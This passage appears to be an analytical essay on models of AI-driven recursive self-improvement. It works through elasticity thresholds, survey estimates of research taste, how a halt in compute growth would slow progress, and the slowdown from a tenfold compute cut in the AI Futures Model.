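A different calculation asks about present AI systems, which help with research but don't do all of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow the loop from better algorithms to more capable models to more productive research and back to better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1 percent change in another, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1:

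$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gained per unit of capability} \times \text{capability gained from algorithms} > 1$$

They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute (2.7 is the base of natural logarithms) adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The condition then holds if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

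To see how close the industry is, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also applies to people's work rather than research as a whole, and adjusting for this with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 reduces the gain to about 5 percent per point.

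The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a figure of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, which covers everything that improves a model, not only its initial training. A gain of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase is equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold increase, about twice the 7 or 8 points implied by the task lengths of Llama and Qwen models. Newer algorithms probably explain part of the gap, because the steeper slope comes from comparing different developers' models.

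| Algorithms improve each year by | Threshold at 15 points per tenfold | Threshold at 7.5 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| × 3 | 15% | 31% |
| × 10 | 7% | 15% |

The threshold is below 9 percent in only one of the four combinations, and below 5 percent in none. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration looks right, but it concerns an average over more than a year. If the reported gain had risen from twofold to fourfold during the last 4 of the 16 points, the recent rate would have been 17 percent. They say the return has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

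### How much better are the best researchers?

The AI Futures Model calculates a company's research effort by multiplying its experiment rate, X, by its average research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding can raise the experiment rate only until compute becomes the limit, but better taste can keep adding to research effort after that because it gets more out of each experiment.

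Evidence on how much taste varies comes from very small surveys. The AI 2027 poll of eight friends covered every kind of research skill, and the estimated gain from a staff as good as its best people was 6.25 times instead of the guessed 4. For taste alone, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations (SDs) above the median, is worth 3.7 median researchers in the newer model, so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5.

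A later survey of 12 people provides some evidence on whether that factor is constant across the range. If taste rises by a constant factor per SD, the gain per SD between a researcher at the 90th percentile and the best should match the gain per SD between the median and the best. The median ratio of the two was 1.01 if the answers referred to a field of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they referred to a field of 100. Both are close to 1, which supports a constant factor within the human range, though 12 responses are weak evidence. But the model keeps applying the factor beyond the range of researchers the respondents have met, until a cap on taste starts to limit the gains. At 9 SDs above the median, it makes a researcher worth about 50 ordinary ones.

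The model assumes that AI systems gain a fixed number of standard deviations of taste for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which makes taste a power of effective compute, with exponent m. Another exponent, β, describes how much harder software is to improve as it gets better. At fixed compute, the growth rate of software is proportional to $S^{\,m-\beta}$, where S is software efficiency. Progress accelerates through taste alone if m exceeds β, so m/β corresponds to r. Under Lifland's parameter values, there is a 38 percent chance that m exceeds β.

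In a rough calculation, the assumed rate of software progress matters more than the survey answers about taste. If Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase applied to taste, m would be 0.22. The modellers' old guess of 4 for someone 3.1 SDs above the median would give 0.23, and the survey's 6.25 would give 0.31. One of the modellers estimates that experiment compute and staff together have increased research effort by about 1.6 times a year. If software efficiency has improved threefold a year over the same period, β is about 0.43, which is above all three values of m, but if it has improved tenfold a year, β is about 0.21, which is below all three.

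### When two guesses agree

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated that if compute stopped growing, overall progress would run at about a quarter of its speed. He based this on his view that about half of algorithmic progress, perhaps a bit more, results from larger hardware. He appears to have assumed that half of all progress comes directly from compute and would stop, while the other half comes from algorithms and would continue at half speed.

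One of the makers of the AI Futures Model checked this with Kokotajlo's parameter values. In the model, coding became fully automated in 2030 by default, but in 2039 if experiment and training compute stopped growing at the start of 2027. Measured from the start of 2027, that is 12 years instead of 3, or four times as long, which matches Habryka's guess.

The match with Habryka's number depends on when compute growth stops. When the modeller stopped it at the start of 2029, automation took about 2.2 years instead of 1.2, a slowdown of less than a factor of two. The existing chips remain in place, so almost nothing changes at first, and the loss builds up over the years. By the modeller's simplified account, experiment compute supplies about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, so without that growth software progress would eventually fall to 30 percent of its normal rate. It would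 average about half the normal rate over the 12 years of the 2027 run. Habryka gave a single number for a slowdown that worsens over time, and the 2027 run happens to last about long enough for the average to match it.

The agreement between these two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they share much of their reasoning. Both attribute roughly half of AI progress to compute, so the check did not test one of the two halvings. In the model, the other halving depends on a 2.5-fold gain from ten times the compute, a figure that comes from interviews and surveys of the same small community in which Habryka formed his view. The modeller had also seen Habryka's guess before he ran the check.

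A rough calculation shows how much that overlap reduces the benefit of averaging. Averaging two equally good estimates reduces the standard error by 29 percent if their errors are independent, but by only 5 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that much correlation, the two estimates will usually be close to each other, whether or not they are close to the truth.

Using a different model, Whitfill and colleagues derived that the growth of task length must be proportional to the growth of compute, given that both have grown at steady rates since 2019. Taken literally, their result implies that progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing, rather than continue at a quarter of its speed. The result depends on an assumption about how spending on compute affects algorithmic progress, and that assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start. The estimate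 of a quarter therefore depends on the structure of the model as well as on its exponents.

### A tenfold cut in everything

In July 2026 the AI Futures Model was applied to a more drastic case, in which a company loses 90 percent of its compute for experiments, for AI researchers and for final training runs. In the median case, progress slows by a factor of about 6, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. This slowdown is relative to a company whose compute stays constant, so it isn't comparable to Habryka's factor of 4, which compares a halt in growth with continued growth.

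The analysis first had to change how the model defines effective compute. Most such models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency. If the cut applies to that accumulated total, the company's best model becomes ten times worse overnight, although nobody has taken it away. If the total stays as it was, every new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut hardly seems to matter. The revised version credits each operation with the software in use when the company spent it:

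$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T \times S$$

Here E is effective compute, T is the rate at which the company uses training compute, and S is software efficiency. Immediately after the cut, capability grows a tenth as fast. Its growth rate then partly recovers, because software keeps improving and the total from before the cut matters less over time.

The lasting slowdown N follows from two exponents: a, for research speed against experiment compute, and β, for how much harder software gets to improve. Once growth has settled down, a company with a tenth of the training compute and N times slower growth needs 10/N times as much software to reach any given capability. That extra software makes the next improvement harder by a factor of $(10/N)^{\beta}$, and the loss of experiments slows research by $10^a$. So

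$$N = 10^{a}\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad N = 10^{(a+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

| Exponent for experiment compute | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (Slack poll, more compute) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 (AI 2027, less compute) | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.65 (the model's limit with abundant labour) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The bottom row fits the published median. During the period the analysis covers, AI labour is so plentiful that experiment compute limits almost everything, and the model's exponent approaches 0.65. Two years before coding is fully automated, the median slowdown is about 5.

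The formula also keeps N between $10^a$ and 10 for any β, so the interval of 3.5 to 8 is narrow partly because of the model's structure. A company that had to retrain its models from scratch after the cut would lose more time than the formula allows. Most of the uncertainty inside the interval comes from how fast software is improving now. The other main source is the exponent for experiment compute, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers.
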